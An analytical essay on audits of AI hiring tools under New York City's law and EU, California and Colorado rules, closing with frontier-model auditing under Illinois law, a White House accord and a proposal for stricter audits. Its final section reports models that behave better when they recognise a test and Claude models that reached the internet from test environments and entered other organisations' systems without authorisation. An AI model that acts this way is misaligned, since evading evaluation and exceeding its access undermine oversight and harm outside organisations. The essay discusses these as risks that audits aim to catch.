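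JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to contain some identical results. DCI Consulting Group conducted all of these audits. The rules allow shared data, so this isn't necessarily a violation, but someone applying to JetBlue would want to know how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants.

Combined data also cannot reveal the problem with employers' cut-offs described earlier if the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 14 are men and 6 are women, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.06 ÷ 0.14 = 0.43, yet the employer can publish the 0.92 and comply with the law.

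With only 20 interviews, the auditor could not be sure that the tool was the cause. If the tool treated men and women alike, a split at least this uneven in either direction would still appear about one time in ten. If ten employers all had the same result, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Combining their data would therefore help if auditors compared the people each employer interviewed. But for tools that give scores, the rules only require auditors to combine the scores and count who is above the median.

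Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone, the whole hiring decision, or some part of it. Two auditors could therefore examine different things at the same employer and both comply.

If there is too little historical data for a statistically meaningful result, the auditor may use *test data*. The department required only an explanation of where this data came from, and deliberately set no other requirements so that good practice could develop. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one audit, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such scores will be similar for every group however the real tool behaves, so the audit could not show whether the tool was biased. The department's leniency allowed this, but the auditor should have known better.

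Some auditors and vendors nevertheless drew confident conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. BABL AI declared that Eightfold's matching software had passed its criteria, in audits where the sex or race of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit with a failing result, but clients that failed may not have published their audits. A pass mainly means that the vendor measured, disclosed and explained its ratios, as Lam and colleagues describe, but an applicant who reads "pass" is likely to think the auditor found no bias.

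### The auditors' experience

Groves and colleagues held their interviews between July 2023 and January 2024, in the first months of enforcement. Most auditors liked the law's aim but thought the law did not work well. One compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better.

Auditors' most common problem was getting data. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but vendors often hold the data and have no obligation to release it. Confidentiality agreements between employers and vendors also made data harder to get. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Some clients that did not record applicants' race or sex wrongly believed this meant their tools could not be biased.

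Auditors who had data were largely free to choose which of it to use. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows from a client's data that would give excellent results. The department's guidance lets an auditor use data from only one region or period, as long as the report explains why. Auditors also lost time when the department switched from averages to the median for scoring tools before the final rules.

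People doing this work disagreed about what an auditor is. Some calculated the ratios and wrote the report, while others helped clients prepare for an audit or advised them on reducing bias. A few refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. Many audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some employers had their own staff do early audits and argued that a separate department was independent. That seems plainly against the rules, which bar anyone who works for the employer from doing the audit.

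Several of the auditors interviewed also saw benefits, saying the law had given clients a reason to document their systems and discuss the risks. One reported that employees outside the technical team had come to feel entitled to a say in how the company used AI. The auditors had an interest in describing this broader advice as useful because they also sold it, and two said it was more profitable than the audits. *Code & conduct* (2024), an Ada Lovelace Institute policy paper based on the same interviews, credits the law with creating a standard test but says it "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer.

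### How the city enforced the law

In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the city council that the department had no particular knowledge of AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to implement the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). It had consulted the city's technology office, held round-table meetings with auditors, businesses and civil-rights groups, and published guidance. Mayuga described the department's approach as "education-first" and said it had not received many complaints.

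A lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying. In its guidance, the department asks people to include the tool's name and type in a complaint, but an applicant whose employer gave no notice will probably not know that a tool was used.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt summarise it in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI, which audited the HireVue tools above. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring software. Most of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

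The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits, which it located through the work of the Cornell researchers and the ACLU, and found very little non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. One company could account for several of these, so the count does not mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law. But the results differ so much that at least one of the reviews must have been done badly, and the department had made little use of the city's technical experts.

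All 32 of those companies had published something, so even a careful review of them would have missed the most serious violations, those of any employer that used a covered tool and published nothing.

Wright and colleagues had thought the law did not let the department investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the department could do so but rarely did. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, check each year whether employers had renewed their audits, and consult the technology office when reviewing the audits.

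The department declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, to set up a system for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. If it keeps its promises, it will handle complaints better, but employers that publish nothing will still be fairly safe from enforcement unless an applicant reports them.

The law firm DLA Piper, which advises employers, took the criticism more seriously. Its *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) warned that pressure on the department could lead to stricter enforcement, and encouraged employers to prepare.

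### The employers' side

Employers have some reasonable complaints. They must get an audit of software they did not build, using data that a vendor may refuse to release. They must decide whether a score "substantially" assists a decision, and a difference of a few percentage points in the score's weight can change the answer. Complying may produce evidence for people who want to sue them, while a competitor that decides its tool is exempt avoids the cost and the risk.

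Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers had responded to the law by giving up AI hiring tools, even though the city was not enforcing it. This reduces bias from algorithms, but it may not reduce discrimination. Human recruiters could be better or worse than the software, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for them, so an applicant who reads a bad audit has no way to compare the two.

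Industry also helped narrow the law. Groves and colleagues read 46 public comments on the draft rules from January 2023. Civil-society groups often wanted to remove the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to exempt themselves, but businesses wanted to keep it, and it stayed. Businesses reasonably argued that the law should not cover every trivial use of software, but the final definition also exempts significant uses.

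### The law, the department or the auditors?

Each problem has a different remedy, and some would remain even if every auditor were honest and the department enforced every rule:

| Problem | What auditors could do | What the department could do | What the law or rules could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers decide that their tools are exempt | Nothing | Inspect how employers use the scores | An audit of any tool that scores or ranks applicants |
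| Employers hide bad audits | Nothing, if the client controls publication | Search for missing audits and fine employers | Filing every audit in a public register |
| Sex or race is unknown | Report a range, and the selection rate for the people left out | Recommend both in its guidance | Both figures in every summary |
| The median hides the effect of a cut-off | Add ratios at the cut-offs employers use | Recommend this in its guidance | Ratios at those cut-offs |
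| Test data has no connection with the tool | Refuse to use it | Reject the audit | Minimum standards for test data |
| A low ratio has no consequences | Advise the client to act, if the auditor's role allows it | Refer possible discrimination to the city's human-rights commission | An explanation, a repair or a minimum ratio |

The law's narrow scope and lack of consequences probably did the most damage, because neither auditors nor the department could fully make up for them. Some of this was beyond the council's control, since a city can regulate employers within its borders but has little power over a software vendor in another state. The department's poor handling of complaints and the auditors' use of random numbers were avoidable under the existing law.

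A public register of audits would be a good first step, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend one, as do Wright and colleagues. Employers would find it harder to replace or withdraw an embarrassing audit, and the department would not have to search hundreds of websites to learn which employers had renewed their audits. The register would help less with employers that claim an exemption, unless they also had to file the claim and the reason for it.

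Wright and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. A low ratio would then have consequences, but clients would also benefit more from a lenient auditor. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 390 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.78. An auditor who finds a reason to drop 50 rejected women from the data can raise the ratio to 0.82. At present, that only makes the client's table look better. With a minimum of 0.8, it would allow the client to keep using the tool. The city should therefore control how auditors choose the data, and recheck some of their work, before it makes a tool's legality depend on the result.

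## Will an assessment made today meet what a regulator requires later?

Employers in New York learned in 2021 that they would need bias audits, but did not learn exactly what auditors would calculate until April 2023. The vendor of the résumé-ranking program now faces similar uncertainty about broader laws in Europe and other US states. It could pay a consultancy for an ethical risk assessment now, or wait until regulators decide what they will require.

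Hasan and colleagues think assessment should not wait for regulation. Assessors have no fixed criteria to follow, so they can examine whatever they expect a future law to cover and still adapt the work to the client. What they learn could help regulators write better criteria and help auditors apply them, particularly in a law's early years. Once audits are compulsory, a consultancy can help its client prepare for the audit and later use it as a starting point for broader advice. Hasan and colleagues therefore expect assessments to remain important after audits become routine.

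This argument depends partly on whether assessors can predict what the law will require. In 2022, Hasan and colleagues expected the EU's AI Act to come into effect in 2023, which was wrong by years. They also listed the Act as an example of an audit, but that label does not fit most of the uses it treats as high-risk, including hiring.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

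The high-risk rules were due to apply to hiring software from 2 August 2026. A few weeks before that date, legislators postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to hiring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A hiring software vendor that started preparing in 2022 would have done so about five years before the rules applied.

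One reason for the delay was that the *harmonised standards* were late. These European technical standards spell out how to meet the Act's general requirements, and the law presumes that a company following them complies. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. The vendor therefore has to decide for itself questions such as what counts as adequate test data.

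By December 2027 the vendor will need a process for managing risks, suitable data, technical documentation, logs, instructions for employers, and a way for people to oversee the program. It must also do a *conformity assessment*, a check that the product meets the Act's requirements. Under the rule reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*, the company does this check itself for hiring software and most other uses in Annex III. No *notified body*, an outside organisation that a government has designated to do such checks, is involved.

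According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and checks that its development process matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and registers the program in an EU database.

Even specialists can get wrong who must assess a system. Verma and colleagues write that notified bodies will evaluate employment systems through external audits, which contradicts Article 43. Of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can require a notified body, and even then a company that has fully applied harmonised standards may assess the system itself. The Commission can later require outside assessment of hiring software, after considering how well self-assessment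 works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

In Hasan and colleagues' terms, the Act requires the vendor to do something between an assessment and an audit. As in an audit, the criteria are legal and the answer is yes or no, but the vendor judges its own product. Hasan and colleagues' mistake helps their case, because an advisory assessment's main weakness is its lack of independence, and the Act does not require independence for hiring software.

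The 2026 amendments also affect how assessors can test for bias. Hasan and colleagues want test data with self-identified race and other sensitive attributes, which EU privacy law restricts. The amended Act lets companies use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. This reverses Hasan and colleagues' preference for real résumés over synthetic ones. A company must also keep the sensitive data from "other parties". Read strictly, this could prevent an outside consultancy from handling the data, and the vendor would have to run the tests itself.

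If a vendor puts its program on the EU market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once it significantly changes the design, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 anyway. Suppose consultants find in 2028 that the model marks down group B, and that correcting this requires a significant redesign. If the vendor fixed the fault, it would have to comply with all the high-risk rules, so it would have a reason to leave the fault alone. How often this happens will depend on whether regulators treat ordinary retraining as a significant change. A vendor that has its program assessed now can make the repair before 2 December 2027, which is a better reason to start early than any Hasan and colleagues give.

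Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments for the opposite reason. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes were more cosmetic than real and mostly gave the EU more time. If the changes were mostly cosmetic, the work of a vendor that has already prepared would still be largely relevant in 2027.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

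The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent auditor check every year whether they are meeting their obligations under the Act. Those obligations include assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or damage to fundamental rights and democratic processes. The Act would apply to the résumé-ranking program only indirectly, for instance if a very large platform used it to recommend members to employers.

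*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) examines the Act and the Commission's detailed rules for these audits. The platform appoints the auditor, whose fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must also have no conflict of interest, such as one from selling the platform consultancy or training on the matters under audit. A consultancy that had helped the platform list its risks therefore probably could not do the audit.

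The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, with a "reasonable level of assurance". This term from financial auditing means that the auditor is fairly confident but guarantees nothing. The report is published without the parts considered confidential. The auditor must attach the contract with the platform and give details of the staff who did the work. Northeastern's researchers chose to disclose their contract with pymetrics. These rules make such disclosure compulsory, despite objections from companies including Google.

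Terzis and colleagues still think the safeguards are too weak, mainly because the platform drafts the benchmarks for its own audit. An auditor who thinks a benchmark is poor can comment on it, but the audit opinion is then "positive with comments".

Suppose the platform's benchmark for the résumé-ranking program is an impact ratio of at least 0.8, measured at the median. The program passes, but the auditor notices that the ratio is much lower among the top tenth and recommends a different benchmark for next year. The platform could still get a positive opinion, and readers would learn about the problem only if they found the auditor's comment.

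Auditors may also leave something out if they explain why they could not audit it. Terzis and colleagues worry that auditors will omit the questions that matter most to society, because those are often the hardest to answer with a standard test. A large firm can hire a specialist to examine the algorithms, but a specialist who wants more work has a reason to be lenient, and the firm may suppress a critical finding.

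The companies facing these audits objected to the required level of assurance for a different reason. Google argued that auditors would apply it inconsistently in a field with few established rules. Booking.com said that other sectors generally reserve it for highly quantitative subjects. Both companies would benefit from an easier standard, but Terzis and colleagues agree that the required level is poorly suited to open-ended social questions because it assumes auditors share settled methods.

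Britain's Online Safety Act gives Ofcom, the communications regulator, more control over who does the work. Ofcom can appoint a "skilled person" to report on a platform, or approve someone the platform suggests. This is closer to the central assignment that worked in Gujarat, but Ofcom expects to use this power mainly in more serious cases, so it does not replace a regular audit.

### Who gains from the European rules?

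Terzis and colleagues expect the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) to benefit most. The draft audit rules did not mention firms that already audit a platform's accounts. The final version says that such firms should not be excluded, which Terzis and colleagues call a clear invitation to the Big Four. They doubt that a firm would readily publish a negative report on Google's or Meta's algorithms if it also audited the company's accounts.

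There is a precedent from 1868, when accountants whose names survive in Deloitte and PwC helped write a British law on railway accounts. The law required a form of bookkeeping in which their firms specialised, and the firms became major railway auditors.

Terzis and colleagues also describe two alternatives. In the first, start-ups could win the market, though their investors and clients would then influence what they measure. In the second, universities and non-profits could lead, with funding that does not depend on the companies they audit. Terzis and colleagues see little in the law that would produce the second outcome, and think small firms may end up working for the accountants as subcontractors or being bought by them.

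Their evidence is only suggestive, because they published before the first audits under the Act had appeared and relied on legal texts, consultation responses and the firms' own marketing. Winning the contracts would not show that the Big Four do the work badly. Losing a client would matter less to a firm with thousands than to a consultancy with five, although a platform that buys several services from the firm would be a large client to lose.

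The AI Act does not require an outside audit of hiring software, so vendors are more likely to pay for help with their documentation and self-assessments, the kind of advice that BABL AI and other consultancies sell. Job applicants benefit less, because vendors do not have to show them the technical documentation.

### California and Colorado

California's new rules on automated decisions, made under its privacy law, also rely on companies to assess themselves. The rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that they apply only to businesses the privacy law covers, so many automated systems may fall outside them. A covered employer that lets the program replace, or substantially replace, a recruiter's judgement must write a risk assessment that weighs the risks to applicants' privacy against the benefits. It must review the assessment at least every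 three years and update it after a material change. It must send a summary to the state's privacy agency but does not have to publish anything.

California's new register of AI auditors, by contrast, does not require anyone to have an audit. The state does require independent audits of some systems. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that a law signed in September requires child-safety audits for companion chatbots that interact with minors.

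Legal requirements can change suddenly, as they did in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, would have required companies to carry out impact assessments when they used AI for important decisions about people. In May 2026 the state repealed the Act and replaced it with SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

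*科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) describes the duties under Colorado's new AI law, which applies when technology "materially influences" a decision about someone's job, housing, credit, healthcare or similar interests. The vendor must tell employers the program's purpose, known limits, types of training data and proper use. Employers must keep records and tell applicants about the program before using it. If they reject someone, they have 30 days to explain the decision and the program's role in plain language. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask a person to reconsider the decision.

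The duties that 葉 lists include neither an impact assessment nor an audit. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the revision as a shift from the technology itself to its real-world outcomes. That description is fair for individual applicants, but none of these duties would reveal that the program interviews men at nearly twice the rate of women. Each rejected woman could get an accurate explanation of her own result without anyone noticing the pattern.

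Businesses still did not know the details two months before the start date. The state's attorney general had proposed both a low and a high threshold for "materially influence". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would appear only shortly before they applied, and asked for at least 12 more months. The attorney general offered instead to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Until 2030, companies will also generally have 60 days to correct a violation.

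Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the state had suspended enforcement because of a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. Crenshaw and Zweifel-Keegan, both writing later, still treated 1 January as the date, so relying on a suspension would be risky for a vendor.

### How the laws compare with an assessment

| | Advisory assessment | EU AI Act, for hiring software | EU Digital Services Act | California's privacy rules | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
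|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object examined | The program and how people use it | The vendor's product, documentation and quality management | A very large platform's compliance with the Act | A business's use of personal data in automated decisions | No general examination; the duties concern individual decisions |
| Criteria | The assessor's own framework | Legal requirements, with most harmonised standards unfinished | The Act's obligations, with benchmarks that the platform drafts | Required contents, but the business weighs risks and benefits | Legal duties, with detailed rules still in draft in October 2026 |
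| Assessor | A consultancy that the client hires | The vendor | An independent auditor that the platform chooses | The business | None |
| Output | Findings and advice | A declaration of conformity | An opinion: positive, positive with comments, or negative | A written risk assessment | Records, notices and explanations |
| Publication | Only what the client agrees to | An entry in an EU database | The report, without confidential parts | None, but the agency gets a summary | None, but applicants get notices and explanations |
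| Frequency | When the client asks | Before sale, and after a substantial modification | Every year | Before use, then at least every three years | With each decision |

Only the Digital Services Act requires an independent audit. The AI Act and the California rules require companies to assess themselves, and a consultancy could help with either.

### Taking one assessment through these laws

Suppose the consultancy finishes assessing the résumé-ranking program at the end of 2026. Its file contains a list of harms, interview notes, the program's false-negative rates for groups A and B, and advice to the vendor.

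The list of harms is the easiest part to reuse. It would give the vendor a start on the risk management that the AI Act requires, and an employer in California could use the entries on privacy. If the consultants recorded that recruiters misread a score of 70 as a 70% chance of success, the vendor could warn against this in the instructions that both the EU and Colorado require.

Hasan and colleagues' advice may also apply to later requirements. They recommend telling people that an algorithm is in use and what data it collects, which overlaps with Colorado's notice to applicants. They also warn that explaining why an algorithm produced a particular result can be very difficult, and that sometimes only a partial explanation is possible. The vendor should find out in advance whether it can explain its rankings, because an employer will have 30 days to explain one to a rejected applicant.

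Regulators seem willing to accept some reused work. California's rules let a business use an assessment it made for another purpose, as long as it adds whatever is missing. In the EU, organisations that must assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights may refer to their existing data-protection assessment instead of repeating it. When a very large platform contains an AI system, the platform's risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act are the starting point for checking that system under the AI Act. But both EU examples involve work done for another law, so they do not show that regulators would accept a consultancy's private framework.

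The vendor would probably have to redo the bias figures. In the earlier example, the impact ratio among qualified applicants was 0.89. New York City's law requires selection rates among everyone who applied, qualified or not. Suppose the applicants also include 600 unqualified people from group A and 300 from group B, and the program accepts 10% of each:

| | Qualified applicants accepted | Unqualified applicants accepted | Total accepted | Selection rate |
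|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 360 of 400 | 60 of 600 | 420 of 1,000 | 42% |
| Group B | 80 of 100 | 30 of 300 | 110 of 400 | 27.5% |

The impact ratio is now 0.275 ÷ 0.42 = 0.65, well below the four-fifths threshold. Both ratios are correct, but the consultants could not have calculated the lower one because they had no data on unqualified applicants. They had good reason to leave those people out, since they wanted to know whether the program wrongly rejected anyone, but a later regulator may ask a different question.

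Assessors could reduce this problem by testing a full set of applicants and keeping a table of how many people in each group received each score. Someone could then calculate the ratio at any cut-off years later. In the EU, the table would also be easier to keep than the underlying records, because a company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period. Very small groups would still need care, because a count of one or two could identify a person.

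Even with better records, the assessment would lack fixed criteria and an independent opinion. The consultants agreed the scope with the vendor, which they then advised, so they could not credibly turn their report into an audit by adding a verdict. An auditor could use the file to decide what to check, but would have to verify the evidence and form a separate opinion. The file also describes the 2026 model, so much of it may be out of date if the vendor has replaced that model by December 2027.

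### Is early work wasted?

A vendor's lawyer might advise putting off an assessment. Companies that had prepared impact assessments for Colorado's 2024 law now face a law that apparently does not require them. In New York, auditors lost time when the city changed its calculation from averages to medians. Harmonised standards could cause similar delays for vendors in Europe. In the meantime, a written list of harms might help someone sue the vendor.

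This is a good argument against paying for work that follows one draft law closely, but a weaker one against finding out how the program treats people. Forms, thresholds and prescribed calculations can change until the last moment, so the vendor should leave them until late. The laws above differ on who should write what and when, but most require someone to find out what the program does, what its limits are and whom it could harm. A company that had listed the harms for Colorado's old law could still use the list to write the instructions and explanations the new one requires.

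Waiting also affects applicants. Suppose 100 qualified people from group B apply each month, and an assessment leads the vendor to cut its wrongful rejection rate for them from 20% to 10%. If the vendor does this in December 2026 instead of December 2027, about 120 fewer people are wrongly rejected. That benefit doesn't depend on guessing the law correctly. Hasan and colleagues would have a stronger case if they relied more on such benefits and less on preparing for future audits, since their own prediction about the AI Act shows how hard it is to know what to prepare for.

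### Do firms end up writing their own rules?

A more serious objection is that early assessments may influence the law too much. When regulators have no standard of their own, they may adopt whatever companies already do. A vendor that has measured impact ratios at the median for five years will have the data, software and trained staff to support it, and can tell a regulator that any other method would be expensive. The regulator might then adopt a test that the vendor knows it can pass.

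The audits under the Digital Services Act show how this could happen even with an independent auditor. Terzis and colleagues predict that platforms and auditors will adjust the benchmarks together from year to year, until the benchmarks become a fixed standard that few outsiders have influenced. If auditors' benchmarks differ in the meantime, platforms may choose auditors whose benchmarks are easier to meet, which is another form of opinion shopping.

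Hasan and colleagues want "independently established" criteria and do not propose that companies write them. They suggest only that the people who write the criteria should learn from assessments, which is sensible because assessors see how people use these systems in practice.

Regulators can learn only from assessments they can see. A regulator who read Hasan and colleagues' paper would learn their method but, because of client confidentiality, not how often they found serious harms or what kinds they found. The assessments companies choose to publish would probably make the industry look better than it is.

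When the European Commission considers whether hiring software needs outside assessment, it must take into account how well self-assessment protects people, and much of the evidence will be in files that vendors wrote about themselves. National authorities could request a random sample of those files and have outsiders repeat some of the tests. If the results matched the vendors' figures, the Commission would have a reason to keep the present system. Otherwise, it would know which requirements vendors were misjudging before it wrote rules for outside assessors to check.

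## Do the same lessons hold for developers of the most capable models?

An outsider who repeats a hiring vendor's bias test can usually tell whether the vendor's result was correct. Outsiders have a much harder time checking a *frontier developer*, a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The harms people fear most from these models include help with making biological weapons and a model escaping its developer's control. Auditors have no set of past cases to calculate how often these harms occur.

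Suppose testers ask a model for help with a weapon in 1,000 different ways, and it refuses every time. Its true failure rate could still be 0.3%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 3,000 failures, and a single one might be catastrophic.

This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A frontier model may recognise a test and behave better, whereas the résumé-ranking program scores a résumé the same way even if an auditor submits it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes.

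There are also very few clients. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, ran a pilot assessment early in 2026 that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)). An evaluator who offends one of these four could lose access to a quarter of the field, whereas an auditor of hiring software who offends a vendor can look for another.

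Refusing payment removes only part of this pressure. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release under an unpaid agreement, but it still needed Anthropic to let it use the model and answer its questions. An evaluator like this depends on the developer mainly for access instead of fees.

### What Illinois will require

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement, part of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

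The Act deals with *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. The auditor then checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, including that it follow its own framework.

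The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the Act. The developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

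Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

These reporting duties are stronger than New York City's, but the developer writes much of the standard, as platforms do for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. Illinois lists the subjects a framework must cover but doesn't set a maximum level of risk. A developer could set a recklessly high threshold for taking action, stay below it, and pass. A developer that breaks its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, so its lawyers may advise it to promise less. For the smallest company covered, $3 million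 is about 0.6% of annual revenue.

The Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. It does not specify who judges competence or which standards suit this kind of audit. California's register of auditors would not settle the question of competence, since the people on it are not tested.

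Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm could advise a developer on its framework and then audit compliance with it. The developer chooses the auditor, and nothing in the Act prevents it from looking for one who will give a favorable opinion.

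Another gap is that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report (DLA Piper, 2026). The Act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. They should have given officials the power to demand them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

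1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

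The controls should also ensure that models do not hack into other systems. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed such incidents. Anthropic, for example, reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms in similar words. Mascellino describes reports to the board but mentions no reports to the public.

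Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may do the outside assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep their promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls and let it examine only a few of them.

The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Rules that favoured accredited firms would bring Schellman business, but the criticism is still correct, and New York's law had a similar weakness. Desai also concedes that experience with internal controls does not qualify someone to judge a model's behaviour, and that technical evaluators may not be qualified to assess internal controls. Because the accord says "auditor or evaluator", a company can choose the kind of expert less likely to find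 its problem.

### A proposal for stricter audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, had set out a much fuller scheme that January. They want auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims, and to judge developers' practices against their own policies, regulations and the best practice in the industry. The auditors would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
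- unintended behaviour, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal
- theft of models or of users' data
- wider social harms, such as addiction to AI

They would examine the whole company, including models it uses internally but has not released. Davis and colleagues made the same argument about aviation, and it is stronger here because a frontier model could cause harm while its developer is still testing it, as the hacking incidents showed. The résumé-ranking program can't harm applicants until an employer uses it.

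Brundage and colleagues also want reports to state how confident readers should be in them, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mostly comment on a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors use more non-public information, trust the company's statements less, and look more broadly at the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet do an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

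A scale like this would have helped readers of HireVue's press release, who could not tell how much ORCAA had accepted without verifying. But someone other than the client and the auditor would have to check the assigned level, since both would want it to be high.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees financial auditors. The non-profit could punish bad auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for favourable auditors. People would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry.

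The proposal also deals with audits going out of date. A conclusion about a frontier model can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing areas such as governance, review new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. Illinois's annual audit suits the slow-changing areas much better than the other two categories.

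The authors include people from METR, AIUC and other organisations that evaluate or certify AI, so some of them could gain from the scheme. They don't all endorse every claim in the paper. The scheme's most ambitious parts also depend on methods that nobody has invented, and a developer could fairly ask what it should do in the meantime.

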